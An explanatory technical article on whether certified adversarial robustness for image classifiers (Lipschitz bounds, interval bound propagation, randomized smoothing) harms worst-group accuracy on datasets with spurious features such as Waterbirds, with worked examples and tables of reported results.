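# Certified Input Robustness and Worst-Group Accuracy on Data with Spurious Features

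## Spurious features, minority groups and robustness certificates

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new examples that it labels correctly. A classifier with high accuracy can still be unreliable in two ways. It may rely on a cue that goes with the right answer in most training examples but misleads in the rest, a problem studied in research on spurious correlations. Its answer may also flip after a change to the input too small for a person to notice. Researchers in certified robustness look for mathematical proofs that no such flip can happen. Each problem has its own measures and training methods, and researchers do not yet know whether making a classifier resist changes to its input lowers its accuracy on the examples where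 the cue misleads.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) built it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Each image is labelled waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird (all other species), and its background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

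In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, a part of the input that determines the label in every group. The background is a spurious feature because it goes with the label in most training examples but does not determine it. Each group contains the examples with one combination of label and spurious-feature value, so Waterbirds has four groups. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) defines the majority group of a class as the group whose spurious feature appears in most of the class's training examples, and counts the other examples of the class as minority. The minority groups in Waterbirds are therefore landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

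The table gives the training counts from *ExMap* (2024) and the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy when going by background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
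| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

This classifier uses no information about birds, but its average accuracy is 95%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, is zero.

The ordinary way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is larger for worse predictions. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, its 40% error rate lowers the average by less than half a percentage point, because the group's weight in the average is only 1.2%.

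That weight is a convention, so averages from different papers may not be comparable. The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the small groups have enough images to measure. Sagawa and colleagues then weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the skewed training set. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, report an average of only 84.1% for ERM on the same data, with a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Their average is probably lower because they don't reweight the balanced test images. This choice does not affect worst-group accuracy.

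The second standard dataset is CelebA, with 162,770 training portraits of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men form the smallest group, with 1,387 portraits. Sagawa and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy at 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The gap also appears with more than two classes. On SpuCoSun, which has four classes and sixteen groups, Joshi and colleagues measured 96.0% on average and 29.3% on the worst group.

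Why does ERM settle on the background? A simple model from Park and colleagues gives one answer. It treats each image as a vector of numbers computed inside the network, and assumes that the vectors of each group form a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape $\Sigma$ for all four groups. Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the shift between the clouds of the two labels on the same background, and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the shift between the two backgrounds for the same label. If the minority groups are almost absent from training, ERM arrives at a weight vector $\beta$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}}+\Delta_{\text{spur}})$, and its error rate on the minority groups is

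$$\Phi\left(\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\,\|\beta\|_\Sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\|\beta\|_\Sigma$ is the spread of the classifier's score within one cloud.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each group is a spherical Gaussian with unit variance, with a core shift of length 2 and a perpendicular spurious shift of length 4, so the background is easier to distinguish than the core feature. ERM then misclassifies 1.3% of majority-group examples and 91% of minority-group examples, while a classifier that used only the core feature would misclassify 16% of every group. Even when 5% of the examples are in minority groups, the classifier that relies on the background has the lower average error, about 6% against 16%. In this model, ERM relies on the spurious feature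 because doing so lowers the average loss, not because the optimisation fails.

Group DRO (short for group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the objective. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \text{average loss of } \theta \text{ on group } g.$$

Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore come to dominate training. After tuning, and with enough regularisation to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to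 93.5%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9%.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not at test time. It also needs minority-group examples in the training set. In the Waterbirds experiments in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Group DRO beat ERM on both reported accuracies when the training set included the minority groups, but fell below ERM on both when it didn't.

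### What a certificate guarantees

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier $f$ robust at an input $x$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $f(x')=f(x)$ for every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A certificate is a proof that the prediction at an input stays constant over a stated set of changed inputs. The certified radius is the perturbation size up to which the certificate holds. It is a lower bound, since the prediction may stay constant over a much larger distance than anyone can prove.

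The distance between two images can be measured with the $\ell_2$ norm, which gives the straight-line distance when each pixel value is treated as one coordinate, or with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which gives the largest change to any single pixel value. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image therefore contains every image in which no pixel value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$.

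A classifier can be robust or certifiable without being both. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. For a linear classifier, an exact formula always gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier mislabels an image, a certificate for that image guarantees that every nearby image gets the same wrong label. A classifier that labels every input "landbird" has a certificate of unlimited radius everywhere, but it misclassifies every waterbird. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. At radius zero it equals clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs classified correctly.

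### Three ways to get one

Checking exactly whether a network is robust at an input is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Most practical methods therefore use bounds that require less computation.

The Lipschitz margin bound starts from the vector of scores $F(x)$, one score per class, with the highest score deciding the prediction. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the input, so a perturbation $\delta$ moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. Let $y$ be the predicted class and $j$ any rival. The gap $F_y-F_j$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has $+1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the perturbation can shrink the gap by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$.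 Write $M(x)$ for the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The prediction cannot change while the possible shrinkage stays below the margin, and this gives the certified radius

$$r(x)=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have $L=1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The second network's margin is thirty times smaller, yet its prediction is secure over more than three times the distance, so a large margin is little evidence of robustness without a known bound on how fast it can fall.

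A useful $L$ is hard to find. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. A ReLU has constant 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Ten layers with constant 2 give a bound of 1,024, which may be far above the true value, and a looser bound gives a smaller certified radius. Designers therefore build each layer so that its constant cannot exceed 1, for instance by requiring orthogonal weight matrices, and train with a loss that rewards large margins. Computing the certificate then takes no more work than one ordinary run of the network. The certificate can still be wrong if the code that computes it is flawed. Brau and colleagues describe a formal audit that found exploitable flaws in one well-known implementation.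 That implementation certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius within which attacks succeeded.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a more mechanical route and usually works with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It replaces each input value by an interval and computes guaranteed intervals for everything downstream. Suppose an input has two values, $x_1=1.0$ and $x_2=0.5$, and each may change by 0.1. The intervals are $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $[0.4, 0.6]$. Now take a linear layer with outputs

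$$z_1=2x_1-x_2,\qquad z_2=x_1-2x_2.$$

The lower end of an output is computed from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper end is computed the other way round. This gives $z_1\in[1.2, 1.8]$ and $z_2\in[-0.3, 0.3]$. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it only needs to be applied to the two ends of each interval. The first interval is unchanged and the second becomes $[0, 0.3]$.

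Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the results, and suppose the network predicts class A whenever $h_1-2h_2$ is positive. The lowest value the intervals allow is $1.2-2\times0.3=0.6$. This is positive, so the prediction is certified for all changes up to 0.1. The true minimum over the allowed inputs is 1.2. IBP gives a lower bound because it combines the worst values of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which no single input produces together. This looseness can build up from layer to layer, so networks usually need to be trained with IBP before IBP can certify much about them.

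Randomized smoothing asks nothing of the network's internals. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs any base classifier on each copy, and takes a majority vote. If $p_A$ is the probability of the winning class under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, the vote stays the same within the $\ell_2$ radius

$$r(x)=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

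With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a form of the Lipschitz argument, because averaging over noise turns even a very irregular classifier into a smooth function, and after the transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. More noise widens the radius if $p_A$ and $p_B$ stay the same, but the base classifier then must classify noisier images. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and every prediction takes many runs of the network.

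### Attacks and bounds during training

All this concerns a network that already exists. To make a network robust in the first place, one would like to minimise the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. That worst loss is too expensive to compute, and there are two common substitutes for it. Adversarial training runs an attack, typically a few steps of gradient ascent on the loss within the allowed ball, and trains on the perturbed input that the attack finds. Certified training minimises a guaranteed upper bound, such as the loss at the worst corner of the IBP intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, summarise the relation as

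$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}\ \le\ \mathcal L_{\text{worst case}}\ \le\ \mathcal L_{\text{bound}}.$$

A low value on the right proves robustness, but a low value on the left does not, since a stronger attack might find a worse input. Adversarially trained networks tend to resist attacks well and keep more of their clean accuracy, but they are hard to verify. Minimising the right-hand side also trains the network against perturbations that exist only because the bound is loose, and this usually lowers clean accuracy.

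Both kinds of training change a network's behaviour on each group, and their effects on clean accuracy and certified accuracy should be measured separately. A group's clean accuracy is the share of its unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness at that radius, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 60% of waterbirds on land correctly and a third of those predictions have certificates, giving a certified accuracy of 20%. The 40-point gap consists of correct predictions without certificates, so it does not show that the robustness constraint reduced clean accuracy. Testing for such a reduction requires comparing the network with one trained without the constraint, on the same clean images from the group.

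Average clean accuracy and average certified accuracy can both be misleading. On Waterbirds, a classifier that always predicts "landbird" has 76.8% clean accuracy and 76.8% certified accuracy at any radius when groups are weighted by their training shares. Both accuracies are zero for each of the two waterbird groups.

### Uniform and masked constraints

The robustness requirement used so far is a uniform constraint, which covers changes to every input feature up to some size $\varepsilon$. It requires $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$ for all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. A masked constraint covers only changes to features marked as irrelevant. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for each irrelevant feature and a 0 for every other feature. The requirement becomes $f(x+m\odot\delta)=f(x)$ for all such $\delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so features outside the mask stay fixed. On Waterbirds,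 the mask would be 1 for every pixel outside the bird's outline.

Even a strong uniform certificate may not make a network safe against a change of background, because the change can be much larger than the certified radius. Suppose the background fills half of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and swapping it changes each of its 1,536 values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The $\ell_2$ distance is then $0.3\times\sqrt{1536}$, or about 11.8, roughly fifty times the certified radius of 0.24 in the CIFAR-10 example above. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for a ResNet-50, the same swap has an $\ell_2$ distance of about 82. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm the swap has size 0.3, while a common radius for certified training on CIFAR-10 is 2/255, or about 0.008, so changing a single background pixel from forest green to sea blue is enough to leave the certified ball.

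Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, because a uniform constraint applies equally to the bird and the background. If the bird fills less of the picture than the background, and the pixel values change by similar amounts, then replacing a landbird with a waterbird is a smaller change than replacing land with water. A uniform ball large enough to include the image with the new background therefore also includes the image with the new bird, and a classifier that is constant over that ball must give both birds the same label. A masked constraint requires someone to supply the mask, but it avoids this conflict because it can allow the background pixels to take any value while still letting the prediction depend on every detail of the bird.

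In some datasets, a ball of moderate size reaches the spurious feature, for example in tables with a few numeric columns where the misleading cue is one column with a narrow range. For photographs, a uniform certificate with a small radius does not cover changes to the background. It can affect minority groups only indirectly, because the constraint during training can change which features the network uses and how much room it has left to separate the classes.

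### Certified training in 2026

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write that networks from certified training generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. They also note that the methods with the best results are based on IBP, although its bounds are loose. Training with tighter bounds has produced worse networks. One explanation, which Melis and colleagues take from earlier work, is that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise.

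The strongest recent methods combine the two substitutes for the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises $\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{bound}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between certified and clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues replace the attack term with one that trains the network to match, on the attacked image, the output of a second, adversarially trained network on the clean image. In their comparisons, this gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than a method that matches the two networks' internal features.

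It is less clear how much of this is progress than the individual papers suggest. Most of them report only one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the best achievable combinations of the two for each method, and found that many published results came from poorly tuned settings. When they compared the methods on equal terms, the gains of recent years were smaller, especially at larger radii, and no method was best in every case. MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees, while SABR, which propagates a smaller box placed around an attacked input, did better where clean accuracy was high.

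Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant also have limits. According to Brau and colleagues, doubling the training data raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5%, and nobody has yet certified a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional image networks.

This field compares methods by two accuracies, both measured over the whole test set. A network can therefore improve on both and still get worse on a minority group, such as waterbirds on land.

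## When the certified radius is too large for the minority group

For some datasets and radii, no classifier can provide the certificates and also classify every group correctly, so the minority group loses accuracy however the network is trained. A short argument about distances shows when this happens.

### The distance between two labels

Suppose two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have different labels and lie a distance $D$ apart, and a classifier labels both correctly with a certificate of radius $r$ at each. Its prediction is then constant on the ball of radius $r$ around each input, but the two balls have different labels. If $D<2r$, the midpoint between the inputs lies inside both balls and would have to be assigned both labels. The classifier can therefore be correct and certified at radius $r$ on both inputs only if $D\ge 2r$.

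The two radii need not be equal. If $x$ has radius $r$ and $x'$ has radius $r'$, the same reasoning gives

$$r+r'\le D.$$

The certified radius at one input can exceed half the distance $D$ between $x$ and $x'$, but the radius at the other can then be at most the remainder. If the radius $r$ at $x$ exceeds $D$, the ball around $x$ contains $x'$, so the classifier gives $x'$ the label of $x$, which is wrong.

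For radii $r$ between $D/2$ and $D$, whether $x$ and $x'$ can both be classified correctly depends on which inputs need a certificate. If the prediction must be constant within $r$ of every example, including misclassified ones, then $x$ and $x'$ must get the same label because their balls overlap, so one of them is wrong. If $x'$ doesn't need a certificate of that size, both can be correct.

### A four-point example

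Suppose each input has a core coordinate of $+1$ or $-1$ and a spurious coordinate of $+3$ or $-3$, and the label is the sign of the core coordinate. The two signs agree in 95% of examples, so the majority groups are at $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$. The minority groups, at $(1,-3)$ and $(-1,3)$, each contain 2.5% of the examples. For the majority point $(1,3)$, the nearest input with the other label is the minority point $(-1,3)$, at distance 2. The other majority group is 6.3 away.

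At $r=0.8$, a classifier can be correct and certified on all four groups, since $2r=1.6$ is less than 2, the distance between $(1,3)$ and $(-1,3)$. If the majority groups have radius 1.5, the classifier can still be correct on the minority groups, but their radius is at most 0.5. If the majority groups have radius 2.5, the ball around $(1,3)$ contains $(-1,3)$, and the classifier gets every minority example wrong.

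Three classifiers illustrate the effect on the usual measures. The core rule predicts the sign of the core coordinate, and the spurious rule predicts the sign of the spurious coordinate. The shifted rule also uses the core coordinate, but moves its threshold from 0 to $-0.5$ where the spurious coordinate is positive and to $+0.5$ where it is negative. This puts the threshold farther from the majority group's points.

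| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.8 | At 1.5 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shifted rule | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Spurious rule | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Someone who chose among these classifiers by certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 would reject the core rule, the only one that ignores the spurious coordinate. They would also have no reason to prefer the shifted rule to the spurious rule, even though the shifted rule classifies every minority example correctly and the spurious rule misclassifies them all.

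Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn the distance argument into an exact formula for two equally common classes. They pair examples of one class with examples of the other that lie within $2r$ of them. An example counts as a robust error if any perturbation of size up to $r$ leads to a wrong label, and every classifier makes at least one such error per pair. If the largest possible pairing covers a share $m$ of each class, the lowest achievable robust error is $m/2$. In the four-point example at $r=1.5$, every minority example can be paired with a majority example of the other class. This covers 10% of each class, so the lowest robust error is 5%. That equals the minority groups' share of the data, and a classifier can reach it by giving up robustness on those groups.

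A loss of clean accuracy on a minority group is therefore unavoidable if nearby majority examples of the other class must have correct certificates with a radius larger than their distance to the minority examples. It is also unavoidable if every example must have a certificate with a radius larger than half that distance. At smaller radii, there is a classifier that is correct on every group, but training may still fail to find it, for instance because the constraint shifts weight toward the spurious feature.

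### How far apart the classes are in real datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close common image datasets are to this regime. It calls a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes lie at least $2r$ apart. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance they found between differently labelled training images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The balls around the closest pair overlap once the radius exceeds half that distance.

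| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

In all four datasets, the usual radius is too small for the regions around images of different classes to overlap, though the margin is small in SVHN. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, two of which are copies of one picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. Test images were slightly further from training images of other classes than training images of different classes were from each other.

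Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a perfect robust classifier to exist. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. An example has distance 0 to its own class and at least $2r$ to any other. A perturbation of size $r$ can raise the first distance to at most $r$ and lower the others to no less than $r$, so the prediction holds, except for a possible tie at the exact limit. The proof doesn't depend on how common an example is, so it covers a waterbird on land as well as a waterbird on water, if both are at least $2r$ from every landbird.

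Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) extend the claim to certificates in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They argue that when classes are separated, there is no theoretical trade-off between accuracy, robustness and efficient certification, and that training with Lipschitz bounds is the most promising way to get all three.

None of the four datasets has labels for spurious features, so the measurements do not directly show whether minority groups are in the forced regime. A rough calculation suggests that Waterbirds is also far from it at small radii. Suppose two images of 32 by 32 pixels share a background, and their birds fill a fifth of the picture and differ by 0.2 in each colour value. The $\ell_2$ distance between the images is then $0.2\times\sqrt{614}$, or about 5, so overlap would begin at a radius of about 2.5. That is about ten times the certified radius of 0.24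 that Brau and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 example. Larger images would be further apart.

However, a ball that covers the background swap described earlier needs an $\ell_\infty$ radius of at least 0.3. The closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are only 0.212 apart, so certifying every image at radius 0.3 would force errors even in a dataset without a spurious feature.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, are more pessimistic about CIFAR-10, where they put the ceiling on certified accuracy at 67.49%. The best methods had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Zhang and Sun start from the Bayes error, the error that even the best classifier makes because the same image could belong to more than one class. For example, a blurry picture that looks like a cat might show the back of a dog. A robust classifier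 has to give the same label to all images in a neighbourhood, which in their analysis amounts to blurring each class's distribution, so the classes overlap more.

That ceiling depends on an estimate of the class distributions, which nobody knows exactly. For the images in the dataset, the distances in the table imply that a classifier with perfect certified accuracy exists at the usual radius. People are also a counterexample of sorts, as Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, because human perception supplies the labels and is hardly affected by small perturbations. The ceiling is probably lower than what the best possible classifier could achieve, although ambiguous images must set some limit.

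### A classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

Trained classifiers can fall short even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 93.8% clean accuracy on test images, while adversarial training reached 83.5% at a radius less than a third of the one where overlap begins. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly, so the loss appeared only on new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered part of the loss. With dropout, clean accuracy rose to 85.2% on CIFAR-10, and one robust method reached 95.2% on SVHN, against 96.7% for ordinary training.

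Prach and Lampert prove that this kind of failure can be extreme. For any number $n$ of training examples, they build a family of problems in which the first $d-1$ coordinates of each input are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, with $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$. An arbitrary rule $\phi$ determines the label from these coordinates. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

Reading the sign of the last coordinate gives perfect clean accuracy, and applying $\phi$ to the large coordinates gives perfect clean and robust accuracy. But a learner that has to infer $\phi$ from data sees at most one in 64 of the possible combinations, and because $\phi$ is arbitrary, these give no information about its values on the rest. A small perturbation can set the last coordinate to zero, and the learner then has to guess on almost every input. Every learning method gets less than 51% robust accuracy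 when averaged over the family.

Real images are less extreme but share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions of greatest variance from CIFAR-10, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. They then built a version that kept only the top 16 directions and those beyond the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on this version, while a robust network reached 35%. Much of the information that helps a network generalise on CIFAR-10 is therefore in variations too small for a robust classifier to use.

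According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), a linear classifier may need a number of examples proportional to the input dimension if the classes are separated by exactly the required distance. With some extra separation, the number needed no longer depends on the dimension. A radius just below the point where errors become unavoidable can therefore be achievable in principle but require far more data than is available.

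*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises a further objection to relying on separation. An example can be far from every other class and even farther from the rest of its own, as is often true of minority examples. In the four-point example, $(-1,3)$ is 2 away from the nearest majority group with the other label and 6 away from the majority group with its own label. A 1-nearest-neighbor classifier gets it wrong unless the training set contains enough minority examples nearby. A robust classifier that is right on the minority can still exist, but it is harder to learn. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a shortage of data seems more likely to cause trouble there than overlapping balls.

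### Lipschitz bounds, scores and margins

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that bounding a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't restrict which classifiers it can represent. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing all its scores by $L$ gives a network with constant 1. The highest score remains the highest, so every prediction stays the same, and so does clean accuracy in every group.

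Rescaling makes the constraint easy to satisfy but leaves the certified radius unchanged. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 100 and a margin of 10 has a radius of $10/(100\sqrt2)$, or about 0.07. Dividing its outputs by 100 reduces the constant to 1 and the margin to 0.1, so the radius is still about 0.07.

Béthune and colleagues also replaced the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones and trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to reproduce 99.96% of them. A network can only do this by memorising individual images, so the bound still left it very flexible. In theory, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can match the predictions of essentially any binary classifier. The signed distance to the classifier's decision boundary is one such function, and its certificates equal the true distances.

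Clean accuracy suffers because of how the loss treats the margin. For labels $y=\pm1$ and a single score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, the standard cross-entropy loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature, equal to 1 by default in common software. The loss continues to fall as a correct score grows. A network without constraints can reduce it by scaling up all its scores. A network with constant 1 cannot, because the scores of two inputs may differ by no more than the distance between them. A larger score for one example can mean a smaller score for another.

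The four-point example shows how this can cost the minority its accuracy. Let $a$ be the score in favour of the correct label on the majority groups, and $b$ the same for the minority groups. Opposite labels lie only 2 apart, so $a+b\le2$. The average loss is

$$0.95\log\left(1+e^{-\tau a}\right)+0.05\log\left(1+e^{-\tau b}\right).$$

At $\tau=1$ the loss is lowest at about $a=3.16$ and $b=-1.16$, where the classifier gets every minority example wrong. The core rule also has a version with constant 1, which classifies every example correctly but has a higher loss. Once $\tau$ exceeds about 1.8, the lowest-loss classifier gets the minority right. The scores $a$ and $b$ are 1.30 and 0.70 at $\tau=5$, and 1.15 and 0.85 at $\tau=10$. In this setting each correct score is also a certified radius, so the majority's radius shrinks as the minority gains accuracy.

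The link to the radius is explicit in the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,m-yf(x))$, which stops falling once the score reaches the chosen margin $m$. Minimizing the loss with $m=1.5$ gives the minority a score of 0.5, but with $m=2.5$ the score is $-0.5$ and the minority is misclassified. These thresholds are the same as for the certificates. Lowering $m$ over the course of training could make it easier to classify the minority correctly.

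Béthune and colleagues observed a similar effect in an experiment with two classes, each made of two Gaussian clusters with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The trained network ignored the small clusters as noise at low temperatures but fitted them at high temperatures. They attribute part of Lipschitz networks' poor reputation to the default temperature. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, a small Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

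Higher temperatures shrink certified radii and increase the amount of data the network needs to do as well on new images as on its training set. Prach and Lampert built one Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, depending only on the loss, and no known loss gives both.

### Bounds and noise that go further than the radius

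A method can also remove more sensitivity than the stated radius requires. Zhang and Sun cite accuracy drops of up to 60% from certified training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031. The balls around differently labelled images are far from touching at that radius.

Loose bounds are one likely cause. The small network used earlier to illustrate IBP keeps its prediction as long as its score $h_1-2h_2$ is positive. For changes of up to $\varepsilon$ to the same input, IBP gives a lower bound of $1.5-9\varepsilon$ on the score, while the true minimum is $1.5-3\varepsilon$. IBP can therefore certify a radius of only up to about 0.167, although the prediction is stable up to 0.5. Training would have to change this network to obtain an IBP certificate at 0.3, even though the network is already robust at that radius.

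The gap arises because paths through the network partly cancel. For two linear layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the true effect of an input change depends on the product $W_2W_1$, where positive and negative contributions offset each other. IBP uses $|W_2|\,|W_1|$, with every entry replaced by its absolute value, so nothing cancels. Training to reduce this quantity shrinks weights along all paths, including those that carry the core feature.

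In the four-point example, a bound that stayed loose by a factor of three would turn a requested radius of 0.8 into a true radius of 2.4 for the majority. Every minority example would then be wrong because the true radius exceeds 2, even though the requested radius is harmless. This case is pessimistic because training with IBP also tends to tighten the bounds, and IBP is exact for a single linear unit that depends only on the core coordinate. Loose bounds therefore make a loss of minority accuracy more likely, but not inevitable.

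Randomized smoothing has a different side effect. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that averaging over noise shrinks the decision region of a class, the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to it, when that region is small or narrow. If the region is a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions and there are $c$ classes, it vanishes completely once

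$$\sigma>R\sqrt{c/d}.$$

The dimension matters because Gaussian noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. When $d$ is large, even slight noise in each coordinate moves almost every noisy copy of an input out of a small ball, so the vote picks the class outside the ball.

This can happen to a minority group if the network has learned it as an exception, a small region of one label surrounded by the other. Suppose there are two classes, the region is a ball of radius 0.5, and the images have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. The region then vanishes at a noise level of about 0.013. The lowest level that Mohapatra and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 experiments was 0.12, about nine times as high. Real decision regions are not perfect balls, and longer shapes may survive more noise.

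Smoothing does not harm a flat boundary in this way. In the four-point example, the core rule divides the plane along a straight line, and symmetric noise does not move that line. Whether smoothing lowers a minority group's accuracy therefore depends on the shape of the underlying network's decision regions.

### Accuracy by class under certified defences

Researchers have measured this effect by class on CIFAR-10, but a class is not a group in the sense used for Waterbirds. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and no labelled spurious feature, so a class with low accuracy is neither rare nor tied to a misleading cue. The measurements still show that a robustness method can lower accuracy more for some classes than for others.

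Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and smoothed the networks with the same amount of noise. The table gives clean accuracies, and the radius is averaged over correctly classified images.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Weakest class | Strongest class | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
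| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 |

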